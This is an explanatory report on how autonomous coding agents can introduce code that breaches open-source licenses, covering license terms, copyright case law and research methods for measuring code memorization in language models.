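# Measuring license contamination risk in code produced by autonomous coding agents

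## What license contamination is and how an agent can cause it

A software project has license contamination when it contains code under license terms that the project does not meet, or that its developers do not know they must meet. Programmers have caused it for decades by pasting in code from elsewhere. Coding agents are language models that read and edit files, run commands and work toward a task with little supervision. They can now cause contamination too, and the person who set the task may never learn where the code came from.

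Suppose a small project publishes a file-parsing library under the MIT license, which allows almost any reuse. A maintainer tells an agent to add support for an old archive format. The agent writes a 40-line decompression function, the tests pass, and the maintainer merges it. Apart from two variable names, the function matches part of a file in another project licensed under version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL lets anyone reuse code, but only if they share the result on the same terms. The agent included no copyright line or mention of the GPL with the function.

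If the match is copying and not coincidence (courts have their own tests for that), the project breaks several terms of the GPLv3. SPDX, a project that keeps a standard list of software licenses, reproduces the GPLv3 in full in *GNU Lesser General Public License v3.0 only*. Section 4 requires a copyright notice on every copy and a copy of the license for every recipient. Section 5 adds a dated notice of any changes and a notice that the work is under the GPL. Most importantly here, it also requires whoever distributes a work based on GPL code to license "the entire work, as a whole" under the GPL. A library with an MIT label fails that condition, and under section 8 the project automatically loses its rights in the copied code.

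The simplest remedy is to delete the function and have someone write a new one without looking at the old one. The project could instead keep the function, restore the notices and release the whole library under the GPL, which the MIT license permits as long as the MIT notice stays in place. It could also ask the copyright holder for separate permission. The project's own code does not automatically become GPL code. Releasing the library under the GPL is a condition of permission to distribute the 40 lines, and the project can give up that permission by removing them.

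Section 8 also restores the project's rights provisionally once the violation stops, and permanently if the copyright holder gives no notice within 60 days. A first-time violator who gets a notice keeps its rights by fixing the problem within 30 days. Version 2 of the GPL, which covers the Linux kernel, lacks these cure periods. The software company Red Hat has promised similar treatment for its own code under version 2, and Red Hat's *Increasing Stability and Predictability in Open Source License Compliance* notes that most GPL enforcement concerns that version.

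Deleting the function does not finish the cleanup, because a public repository still serves its old commits, and those contain the function without a notice. Other people may also have relied on the MIT label and already built the library into closed-source products. The project could not grant them rights it never had, and the MIT text disclaims any warranty of noninfringement, so they have little recourse against the project.

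### What licenses require of someone who reuses 40 lines

Permissive licenses, such as MIT and Apache-2.0, allow almost any reuse if notices are kept. *The MIT License*, as published by the Open Source Initiative, requires only that "all copies or substantial portions" of the software include the copyright and permission notices. It does not define "substantial." Forty lines of a 60-line utility would seem to qualify, while forty lines out of half a million might not. Few projects would want to dispute this, though, because adding the notice takes only a minute.

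Section 4 of SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* requires a project that distributes code taken from an Apache-2.0 source to include a copy of the license, mark the files it changed, and keep the copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices that apply to the part it took. If the original came with a NOTICE file, the project must also include the relevant attributions from that file. The project may put its own modifications under its own terms.

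Copyleft licenses go further and require distributed derived works to carry the same terms. They differ in how far that requirement spreads, and Mozilla's *MPL 2.0 FAQ* compares three of them. The Mozilla Public License (MPL), a weak copyleft license, covers any file that contains MPL code. If the agent pastes the 40-line function into an existing 2,000-line file, the whole file comes under the MPL. Putting the function in a new file keeps the existing code outside the license.

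The Lesser GPL (LGPL) is another form of weak copyleft, applied at the level of the library. A program that merely calls an LGPL library can keep its own license, provided that it gives notice of the library and lets users swap in a modified version. But LGPLv3 allows this only if the application uses the library's interface and is "not otherwise based on the Library". A project that complied while it only called the library can therefore violate the license by copying 40 lines of the library's internal code. Under a narrow exception in LGPLv3, compiled code may include small macros, inline functions and templates of ten lines or fewer from the library's header files without further obligations.

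A strong copyleft license such as the GPL applies to the whole program that contains the licensed code. It does not apply to separate works that are merely stored on the same disk, which the GPL calls an aggregate. For cases in between, ifrOSS's *When does independently developed software have to be licensed under the GPL?* says that deciding which components are independent and which derive from the GPL program is a judgment call. A GPL-licensed function pasted into a source file and compiled with the rest of the program is one of the easier cases, assuming that copyright protects the function at all.

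All of these licenses require users to keep notices, so contamination need not involve the GPL, and most of it probably does not. *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes StarCoder, a code model trained only on permissively licensed repositories. Such a model has little GPL code to recall, but it can still contaminate a project each time it reproduces a substantial piece of an MIT file without the author's name. This is much easier to fix than GPL contamination because adding a few lines of text is enough, but whoever adds them has to know whose name to include.

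### The edges of the term

Reusing licensed code is contamination only when the reuse ignores the license's terms. Xu and colleagues object to such reuse, but they also fault earlier work for assuming that models should never generate licensed code. They point out that open-source authors publish their code so that others can reuse it. If the agent had copied its 40 lines from an MIT project and put the original notice above them, the library would comply with the license.

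The second half of the definition, code whose terms a project "does not know it must meet", covers duties that have not yet come due. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions about version 2 of the GNU GPL* that a company may modify GPL code and use it internally without releasing anything. So if an agent adds a GPL function to a company's internal tool, the company breaks no term until it ships the tool to a customer, perhaps years later, when nobody remembers the function. An open-source project takes on these duties as soon as it pushes the commit to a public repository, because that lets others make copies, which GPLv3 counts as conveying the work.

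Machine-learning researchers also use "contamination" to refer to benchmark contamination, in which the answers to a test leak into a model's training data, so the model scores higher than its skill warrants. In license contamination, the unwanted material ends up in somebody's project, and it need not have come from the training data.

### What a coding agent does in one task

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the company's agent gathers context, takes action, verifies the result and repeats. To fix failing tests, the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. It can access the files in the project directory and the terminal, where it can run anything the user could, including git and package managers. It can also search the web. Older inline assistants can read only the file open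 in the editor.

An agent can therefore pull in code that nobody chose to show it. People also see less of the work. Anthropic's default mode for most interactive sessions now uses a classifier to review most actions in the background and block risky ones, so the user does not approve each edit.

Summarization can also cause an agent to lose licensing information. When a long session fills the model's context window (the text it can take into account at once), the software condenses the conversation into a summary. The summary keeps key code snippets but may omit detailed instructions from early on, so an instruction such as "do not copy from GPL projects" could disappear while a snippet from a GPL project stays. Something similar could happen when the agent hands a search to a subagent, a second agent with its own context window, which reports back only a summary. That summary may omit a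 license header the subagent saw. Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file that the agent loads in every session.

### Three routes into a project

An agent can reproduce licensed code from its model's training data without reading any outside file. If the model has memorized a function, its weights store that particular sequence of code, and the model writes it out when a task resembles the function's original setting. Xu and colleagues cite an open-source developer who complained that GitHub's assistant Copilot was reproducing long stretches of the developer's own LGPL code without credit or license. License headers usually sit at the top of a file, so a model that reproduces a function from the middle will not necessarily reproduce the header too. In the session record, which logs the agent's prompts, files read, pages fetched and edits made, the function will appear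 without a source, exactly as original code would.

Retrieval happens during the task. The agent may search the web for the archive format, open a page with a working decoder and adapt it. It may also find code to reuse in the workspace. Many projects keep copies of their dependencies in a subfolder, each under its own license, and an agent that moves a helper function from there into the project's main code can contaminate the project without fetching any new files. When an agent retrieves code, the license is often available to it, and the session record should show what the agent read.

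In source-conditioned rewriting, the agent reimplements an existing project while it has the entire project open. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes the best-known case. In March 2026 the long-time maintainer of chardet, a Python library under the LGPL, had Claude Code regenerate the entire codebase in about five days and published the result under the MIT license. The original author disputes that this was legitimate. Because a rewrite may share little text with the original, the dispute is about whether the new code is independent of the old. Default installations moved to the MIT-labelled version automatically, so companies that update their dependencies without review may have taken in code of unclear status.

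The routes can overlap, since a model that rewrites an open-source project may also have been trained on it. An agent can also add a whole package as a dependency, but a package has a name and usually a license file, which ordinary compliance tools are designed to look for.

Before agents, contamination usually involved a person who knew about the copied code and could have reported it. Kuhn, Williamson and Sandler (2008), in *A Practical Guide to GPL Compliance*, report that companies accused of GPL violations often answered, "We didn't know there was GPL'd stuff in there". They advised having developers send an email about each open-source component they add. That works when the developer knows they are adding one. When an agent reproduces code from its training data, the developer doesn't know, and no document in the project records it.

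### The risk as a chain of factors

For one change that an agent makes, the expected cost of contamination is at most

$$p_{\text{copy}} \times p_{\text{breach}} \times p_{\text{miss}} \times C$$

Here $p_{\text{copy}}$ is the chance that the change reproduces protected code. If it does, $p_{\text{breach}}$ is the chance that the code's license conflicts with the project's or that a required notice is missing. If there is a breach, $p_{\text{miss}}$ is the chance that the project's checks miss it, and $C$ is the cost if the copyright holder finds it. The product is an upper limit because many copyright holders will never find the breach.

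Small risks add up when agents make many changes. Suppose, hypothetically, that one change in a thousand copies code, breaches its license and goes undetected. A project that merges a thousand changes would then have a 63% chance of containing at least one such breach, provided the changes are independent. They may not be, since a model that has memorized a popular function could reproduce it repeatedly. Heavy editing can either raise or lower the risk, because it makes a copy harder for a scanner to catch than an exact one, but the edited code may no longer count as a copy in law.

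Researchers have measured the chance of copying more than the other factors. They typically give a model the opening of a function and compare what it writes with existing code. Xu and colleagues do this and also check whether the model supplies the correct license, which bears on the chance of a breach. The check covers only part of that chance, because whether a license conflicts depends on the project that receives the code, and a test of the model alone doesn't include one. Such tests also leave out retrieval and rewriting, which require an agent working in a repository.

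It is harder to measure how well checks catch copied code. Researchers have tested clone detectors, programs that search for matching code, on collections where the matches are already known. Real projects also rely on reviewers and on the Developer Certificate of Origin, a contributor's signed statement that they may submit the code, and nobody has counted the copies that all of these checks miss. Even a match that a tool finds can go unread. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that when the agent's output matches code in a public GitHub repository, the session logs highlight the match and link to the original. A company can set Copilot to block matching suggestions, but that setting does not block the agent's matches, which only appear in the logs. The agent's commits link to those logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to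 its session logs* (2026), so a reviewer can find them.

The cost is the factor with the least public data. Taylor Wessing lists injunctions, damages, product recalls, contractual penalties and failed acquisitions among the possible consequences, but gives no figures. Settlements rarely supply figures either. Kuhn and colleagues wrote that the Software Freedom Law Center, which enforces the GPL for developers, resolved the vast majority of its cases privately. The cost depends heavily on when someone finds the 40 lines. If a reviewer spots them before the merge, the project loses an afternoon, but a manufacturer that finds them in the firmware of devices it has already sold has to deal with every copy it shipped.

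## When resemblance counts as copying in law

The 40 decompression lines can put the MIT-labelled library in breach of the GPL only if the agent's function derives from the GPL file and the copied lines include something that copyright protects. If the function does not derive from that file, the GPL author has no claim, however alike the two look.

### What the copyright holder has to prove

Copyright protects expression, the particular way an author wrote something. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes ideas, procedures and methods of operation from protection, so anyone may take an algorithm from another program and write new code for it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held similarly in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012) that copyright in a program covers neither its functionality nor the format of its data files. Any project may therefore support the old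 archive format, as long as it doesn't copy another author's code for reading it.

Direct evidence of copying is rare, so American courts let a plaintiff prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works share features that copying would explain. Access means a reasonable opportunity to see the work. A plaintiff with no evidence of access can rely on striking similarity, a resemblance so close that it rules out independent creation. Courts decide case by case whether a resemblance is that close. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) reports that no agreed threshold separates copied code from independent code.

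Proving infringement requires showing both that copying occurred and that the two works are substantially similar in their protected expression. An unused variable left in both programs is good evidence that one programmer copied from the other, but it contains very little protected expression.

Independent creation is a complete defense. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that someone who composed Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" anew, without ever having known it, would hold a copyright in it. Likewise, two programmers who separately write the same function each own their version. Forgetting the source is no defense, though. In 1976 a federal judge held that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the melody of "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord".

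No court calculates anything here, but the evidence combines roughly as in Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{copied} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{independent} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{copied})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{independent})} \times \frac{P(\text{copied})}{P(\text{independent})}$$

Evidence of access affects the last fraction, and similarity affects the one before it. The denominator of that earlier fraction is the probability that someone working independently would write the same text. If half of all competent programmers would write the same two lines, a match can at most double the odds of copying. If only one in a million would, a match can multiply the odds by up to a million, and evidence of access hardly matters.

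### The filtering in Altai

The leading American method for comparing programs comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, which the federal appeals court in New York decided in 1992. A programmer who had moved from Computer Associates to Altai wrote a component there, copying about 30% of its code from his old employer's product. His managers did not know this until Computer Associates sued. A maintainer whose agent has recalled a GPL function is in roughly the same position. Altai then had eight other programmers rewrite the component without him or the old code. Altai still owed $364,444 for the first version, and the appeal concerned the rewrite.

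The court first described the original program at several levels, from its overall purpose down through its modules to the individual lines. At each level, it removed whatever copyright does not protect. It started with elements dictated by efficiency, because a programmer who wants the best solution to a problem may have only one or two ways to write it. It also removed anything in the public domain and elements dictated by outside constraints, such as the hardware, compatibility with other programs or standard industry practice. It then compared the remainder with Altai's program and considered how much the shared parts mattered to the original.

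Altai won because the rewritten component shared no lines of code with the original, and most of the overlapping parameter lists and macros either came from the public domain or followed from what the program had to do. Moumoula and colleagues cite the rewrite as an example of clean-room engineering, in which the people who write the new code see a specification of the original but never the original itself.

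In the decompression function, the filter would remove the magic number that identifies the file type, the order in which the code reads the header fields, and probably the bit operations that the compression scheme requires. It would leave the author's choices, such as how to divide the work between helper functions, what to do with damaged input, and how to word the comments.

It is hard to predict how a court will judge that remainder. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, describes an appeal over a tattoo of Miles Davis that an artist based on a photograph. The jury had found that the tattoo and the photograph were not substantially similar, and in January 2026 the appeals court let the verdict stand. In separate opinions, some of its judges criticized the court's test for similarity.

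### Whether training on public code counts as access

*Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (Ninth Circuit, 2026) quotes the programmers' allegation that GitHub's assistant Copilot trained on "all available public GitHub repositories." If so, a plaintiff could argue that the model had access to every public program on the site up to its training date, since a person who had all those files would plainly have had the opportunity to copy them. It shouldn't matter that the developer who used the model never saw the files, because Harrison was held liable for copying a source he did not remember.

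Defendants can answer that Harrison had at least heard the song, whereas a developer who types a request has had no contact with the GPL file. A model also does not retain most of what it trained on, so the file's presence in the training data is weak evidence of where a particular function came from. And if training counts as access, any author whose public code was in the training data can show access, whatever the model writes. An agent's user would then find it very hard to prove independent creation, even for ordinary code.

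The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument on whether there was access, and the defendants on how much it should count. Copying depends on where a text came from, whether or not anybody knew. But when almost every author can show access, it no longer helps to distinguish copies from coincidences. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), the federal appeals court for the western United States remarked that online availability was diluting the idea of access. It also abandoned a rule under which strong proof of access lowered the similarity a plaintiff had to show. Proof that a model trained on everything therefore doesn't make a weak resemblance sufficient, at least in that court.

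Access can still be disputed in some cases. The model's developer may have left copyleft repositories out of the training data, as with StarCoder, or the code's author may have published it after training ended. The agent could still have fetched the code during the task, but the session record would normally show that. A record with no such fetch rules out retrieval but not recall from the weights, so an independent-creation defense also needs evidence that the model wasn't trained on the code. Checking that requires the training data, which usually only the model's developer has.

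### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent fixes a buffer overflow by adding a length check and an early return, and a GPL project fixed the same bug with the same two lines. The match is poor evidence of copying because many programmers would have written those lines. Even if the agent did copy them, nearly everything about them is needed for an efficient fix, so the filter leaves nothing that copyright protects.

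The fix is safe because it involves so little choice, not because it is short. Taylor Wessing warns that even short snippets can be relevant to licensing, depending on how creative they are. In *Oracle v. Google*, a jury found that Google had infringed copyright in rangeCheck, a nine-line function from a Java file of more than 3,000 lines. Google admitted the copying but argued that it was too trivial to count. The trial judge and the appeals court both disagreed, although the parties had by then agreed on zero damages.

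Quicksort is a standard sorting method, and copyright does not protect methods. Textbook versions of it appear in thousands of repositories under every kind of license, so if an agent's version matches one in a GPL project, it probably matches many others too. In *Ty v. GMA Accessories*, a 1997 case about stuffed toys, the appeals court in Chicago explained that similarity suggests copying when two works resemble each other but do not resemble anything in the public domain. A textbook quicksort fails that test, but a heavily tuned library sort might pass it because its author made many more choices. The engineer who had written rangeCheck for Java later brought Google's nine lines into Android as a helper inside a sorting routine.

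In the third case, the agent writes the 40-line decompression function together with the original's comments, including a remark that a certain check "looks wrong but isn't" and a ticket number from the other project's bug tracker. Nobody would arrive at that ticket number independently. Comments have no effect on how a program runs, so neither efficiency nor the file format dictates them. These comments are strong evidence of copying, and the longer ones are probably also protected expression. If the agent later deletes them, the copyright holder loses the best evidence, but the rest of the function is still copied.

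The forty-line function in the original example matched apart from two variable names and had no telltale comments. A match that long is unlikely to be a coincidence unless the format leaves almost no freedom in how to write the code. If the format allows more freedom, a court would probably find some protected expression in the function, though perhaps not much.

A defendant can also plead fair use. In 2021 the Supreme Court accepted that defense for about 11,500 lines that Google had copied from Java. Those lines declared an interface that programmers already knew, and the Court considered them further from the core of copyright than code that carries out the tasks. The ruling therefore gives less support for copying a decompression function, which carries out a task.

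### Doe v. GitHub and the missing notice

The programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022 over Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, but not for ordinary copyright infringement. According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, Judge Jon Tigar dismissed their fraud claim and several others in May 2023. Their main remaining claim relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids intentionally removing or altering copyright management information. That term covers an author's name, a copyright notice and license terms, which are missing in most license contamination.

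Tigar also dismissed this claim, because the programmers had not met the identicality requirement, which says that the work lacking the notice must be identical to the original (Sinatra, 2024, *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*). District courts disagreed about this rule, and Tigar allowed an early appeal. Bersh (2026) argued in the *Stanford Law Review* for applying the rule to language models, so that only exact matches with training data would create liability. The programmers' lawyers, Saveri, Young and colleagues (2025), maintained in their *Appellants' Reply Brief* that the defendants had conceded the question.

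On September 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal, reasoning that Copilot creates a new work, which never had a notice, rather than removing the notice from an existing copy. It reached this conclusion even though the complaint gave examples of "essentially verbatim" output. A plaintiff therefore needs facts that point to removal. An exact match without a notice is not enough by itself, though it would have been under Bersh's proposal. *Doe v. Github* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief for the defendants, welcomed the result but acknowledged that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal and that AI-generated code has no blanket immunity.

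The decision helps a user whose agent reproduces a function from its weights and omits the notice, at least against a claim under section 1202(b). It may not help a user whose agent downloads a GPL file into the workspace and deletes the header, because the agent has then removed the notice from an existing copy. A case where the agent copies a function from the middle of the file without the header is somewhere between these two. In each case the plaintiff must also prove intent or knowledge, which would be difficult against a developer who never saw the header.

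The judges held that the programmers had forfeited a second theory, that the companies removed notices when they prepared the training data. Two contract claims remain in the complaint. Because nobody had claimed infringement, the ruling doesn't settle whether recalled code infringes the original author's copyright, or whether a user who ships that code does. No later decision appears to have settled either question.

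PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the GitHub ruling one day later to oppose a similar DMCA claim by music publishers. The court in that case scheduled a hearing for October 21.

### GEMA v. OpenAI and copies inside the model

A German court went much further against a model's maker. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, judgment of November 11, 2025) records that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers had turned off web search and asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. The answers contained altered versions of the lyrics.

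OpenAI argued that its models contain only parameters, with no identifiable record of any lyric, and that the user who writes the prompt makes any resulting copy. According to the judgment's headnotes, the Munich Regional Court rejected both arguments. It held that memorization is itself a reproduction, because the text is fixed in the parameters and a prompt can make it perceptible again. The German exception for text and data mining covers the assembly of training data but not these copies. The court inferred memorization by comparing the outputs with the originals, and according to PwC's *LG München* it ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. This is close to the American reasoning about striking similarity, and would apply to a long, idiosyncratic function but not to a textbook quicksort.

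The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose its related revenue and pay damages. OpenAI has appealed, and the appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de. On that day the same court ruled against the music generator Suno. It prohibited Suno from copying certain songs for training (LG München I, 2026), and that judgment is not final either.

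Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court stretched the meaning of reproduction and undermined the exception for data mining. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* explains that a British court, unlike the Munich court, found no stored works in the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion, so the model was not an infringing copy.

GEMA sued only OpenAI, so the Munich court did not have to decide what users are liable for. According to its headnotes, the operator is responsible for outputs because it controls them, but this control can pass to a user who provokes the output. A developer who asks an agent to reproduce a particular GPL library's decoder may well have provoked the output, while one who asks only for support for an archive format has not. The second developer could still be liable after publishing the code, because publication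 is a separate act of copying. Härting, a German law firm, advises companies that rights holders can also seek injunctions and damages from users of AI. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers faces a further risk, because if memorized text in the weights is a copy, the company's download may be one too.

In the United States, copyright holders may bring more claims against users of coding agents than against providers. In *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court held that a service provider is not liable for its users' infringement without evidence that it intended to contribute. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) notes that GitHub argued for this standard in a joint brief. An author could still claim that the model's maker copied the code directly. But the project that distributes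 the code is easier to sue, because direct infringement requires no intent and the copy is public.

### What a violation costs

A copyright holder who wins in an American court can get an injunction and either actual damages plus the infringer's profits or statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. To get statutory damages, the holder must have registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication. Few open-source authors probably do this, and their actual losses may be close to zero unless they also sell commercial licenses. The DMCA provides $2,500 to $25,000 for each removed notice, and most courts don't require registration for these claims, which may be one reason the programmers in *Doe* relied on it.

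Authors can enforce a license even when they have lost no sales. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company copied files from free model-railroad software without the required attribution. A federal appeals court held that the attribution terms were conditions of the permission to copy, so ignoring them could be copyright infringement, not just breach of contract. The company later settled for $100,000.

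Courts have ordered companies that ship products to pay similar sums or more. In 2010 a New York court ordered Westinghouse Digital Electronics, which had stopped defending the case, to pay $90,000 plus legal fees and hand over televisions that contained BusyBox, a set of GPL utilities. In 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay more than €500,000 over a GPL library, in a suit that began in 2011. Both cases involved whole components, and there seems to be no comparable award over a 40-line function.

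The GPL's cure periods protect most first-time violators who act quickly, but they suit human mistakes better than an agent's. The 30-day period after a violation notice applies only to the first notice from a given copyright holder, so a project whose agent repeatedly reproduces the same author's code could lose that protection after one incident. In 2017 many Linux kernel developers joined Red Hat in extending version 3's cure terms to their own code under version 2. MIT and Apache-2.0 have no cure clause, so a project that omits a required notice depends on the author being patient, as authors usually are.

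The main community enforcers of the GPL treat lawsuits as a last resort, but some copyright holders are less forgiving. In Germany, a holder can send a company a warning letter and ask it to sign an undertaking to pay a penalty for each later violation. In the 2010s, a former Linux networking developer used such undertakings to collect repeatedly from companies that violated the license again. A company that signs one and keeps using an agent that has memorized the code could owe a penalty each time that code reappears in a product.

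## What it means for a model to have memorized code

If an agent writes the 40-line decompression function without opening any outside file, either its model has memorized the function or the lines are so predictable that a capable model would write them anyway. A model has memorized a training sequence if its weights store that sequence, so that it predicts the sequence better than general skill would allow. Researchers can't look a function up in the weights, so they test for memorization by extraction, which means trying to get the model to output training data, usually by giving it the start of a sequence. If the model completes the sequence, that is evidence of memorization, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because a different prompt might have worked.

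*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. These are averages for particular models, datasets and tests, so they are little help in judging whether a model has memorized a particular function.

### The 50-token test

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. In the standard extraction test, a researcher takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. In code, 50 tokens might be five lines. The model usually decodes greedily, picking the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same output and the test has a yes-or-no result.

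Greedy decoding can miss memorized text. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg et al., 2024) gives an example from the open model Pythia 12B. The model's most probable token matched the original for the first 36 tokens of the continuation. The correct 37th token ranked second, so the greedy output diverged there and never returned to the original. But when the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step, as many commercial products do in some form, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the entire original.

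Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability of extraction. For a prompt $x$ and an original continuation $y_1, \dots, y_k$, it is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{k} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A single run of the model over the passage gives all of these probabilities, so the measurement takes no more compute than the greedy test. The chance that the passage appears at least once in $n$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. In the Pythia example, 17 attempts are enough for a 95% chance.

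This matters for agents because they produce so much code. A function with a 1% chance of extraction per attempt can easily fail the greedy test, yet it has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 attempts with the same prompt. But real tasks rarely repeat the same prompt, and few begin with the exact lines that preceded the function in its original file.

A long copy is also harder to extract than a short one because the probabilities of its tokens are multiplied together. If a model gives each correct token a 99% probability, it has a 61% chance of reproducing 50 tokens but less than a 2% chance of reproducing 400, which is a plausible length for the decompression function. A model that passes the 50-token test may therefore be unable to reproduce all 40 lines of the function.

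### Allowing for small changes

An exact test would miss the decompression function anyway, because the agent's version has two different variable names. Near-verbatim memorization covers output that matches the original almost token for token, above some stated threshold. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, define its probability by adding up every continuation $y'$ that lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original $y$:

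$$p_\varepsilon = \sum_{y' : d(y', y) \le \varepsilon} P(y' \mid x)$$

The distance $d$ can be the fewest tokens to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. There are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens in a 50-token passage, too many to check, so the researchers follow only the most probable continuations, which gives a lower limit on the total probability. They tested the open model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text and counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%. By that standard, 1.42% of passages were extractable verbatim and 2.57% near-verbatim.

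Counting edits suits prose better than code. If a programmer renames a variable that occurs 20 times, that counts as at least 20 edits, although the new name would hardly matter to a court. Studies of code therefore often use other measures, such as BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many short runs of tokens two texts share.

### Text that a model can predict without having seen it

The main objection to extraction is that models can complete text that was not in their training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes models that completed passages word for word even after researchers had removed them from the training data. The examples include a list of American presidents with their terms of office, a sequence of calendar dates, and the letters of the alphabet. Code is full of similar patterns, such as import lists, functions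 that only return a stored value, and license text. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment with a small OLMo model, licenses and other boilerplate were especially common among the passages the model completed verbatim.

If the objection is right, a match between a model's output and a GPL file doesn't show that the model stored the file. Extraction rates would then overstate memorization, perhaps by a lot.

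Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, respond by measuring how predictable such text is. They collect control passages that resemble the passages under test but that the model cannot have seen, for example because their authors published them after the training data ended. They then compute the extraction probability of every passage in the same way. For a candidate passage and $N$ controls, they calculate

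$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate}}{N+1}$$

They claim memorization only if $\hat{p}$ is no larger than a false-positive rate chosen in advance. With 999 controls and a rate of 1%, at most nine controls may match or exceed the candidate's score. An unseen candidate from the same population would be equally likely to have any rank among the controls, so it would rank in the top 1% only 1% of the time.

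One test of this approach used OLMo 2 32B, with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 control passages from entries dated after the data ended. With ten-token continuations, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate was 1.84%. Predictability alone would therefore produce about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token continuations, the model completed 0.74% of the training passages. The false-positive rate fell to 0.04%, and it came from a single control that turned out to contain text the model had seen.

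The objection is a good reason to distrust short matches, but a much weaker reason to distrust 50-token ones. Cooper and colleagues add that the experiments behind the objection removed exact copies of a passage but may have left near-copies in the training data. This is probably a bigger problem for code, since popular projects have many forks with small changes.

Nobody seems to have run this calibrated test on code yet. It would require control functions that are similar to the candidates, newer than the model's training data and not copied from older code. The last condition is hard to meet because programmers constantly copy old code, and agents may now reproduce it too. A copied function among the controls would at least make the test more conservative, because it would raise the score a candidate has to beat.

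Cooper and colleagues also separate what a model has memorized from what anyone could realistically extract. For *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, they used a later book by the same author to set the threshold for memorization. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel scored above that threshold, but only 12.3% of the novel could be extracted verbatim within 100,000 attempts. Extracting the weakest of the memorized passages would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts. The larger percentage could matter to a model's maker in a court that treats memorized text in the weights as a copy, as the Munich court did with song lyrics, but a project that uses an agent only has to worry about code the agent writes.

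### Comparing two models instead of two texts

Another way to allow for predictability is to give the same prompt to a reference model that never saw the passage. Let $M_T$ be the target model, whose training data included the passage, and $M_R$ a model trained on the same data without it. The passage, with prompt $x$ and continuation $y$, is counterfactually memorized if

$$M_T(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad M_R(x) \ne y$$

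Comparing the target model with a reference model excludes boilerplate because both can complete it. The comparison needs no control passages, but a true reference model would require repeating the whole training run without one passage, which is far too expensive. Researchers usually substitute an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the target model saved before it was trained on the data in question.

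Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, used this method to look for functional memorization, in which a model reproduces what a training function does without reproducing its text. They ran the original function $f$ and the model's version $g$ on $N$ test inputs $I_1, \dots, I_N$ and calculated how often the results agreed:

$$S(f, g) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(I_k) = g(I_k)]$$

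The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two results are identical and 0 otherwise. A function counted as functionally memorized if the target model's version agreed with it on at least 80% of inputs, the BLEU score between the two was below 0.75, and the reference model's version agreed on fewer than 80%. A version with a BLEU score of 0.75 or more counted as near-verbatim.

The study tested four open models, which were OLMo-3 32B, OLMo-3 7B, StarCoder and CrystalCoder. The functions were in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go, but only the OLMo models were tested on all five languages. The researchers kept functions of 10 to 50 lines and used a language model to select those with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules, that an author might reasonably want to protect. They drew 5,000 such functions from most datasets, but fewer for Rust and Go. Each model received a function's signature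 and up to 250 tokens of the code before it, without the function's docstring.

Most real functions cannot run alone, because they call other code, read files or change objects. The researchers therefore had a coding agent, Claude Code, build an environment for each function, write ten test inputs and compare the results. The inputs had to reach at least 80% of the original's lines and produce at least two different results. This took two to five minutes per function and gave a conclusive answer for about 90% of them.

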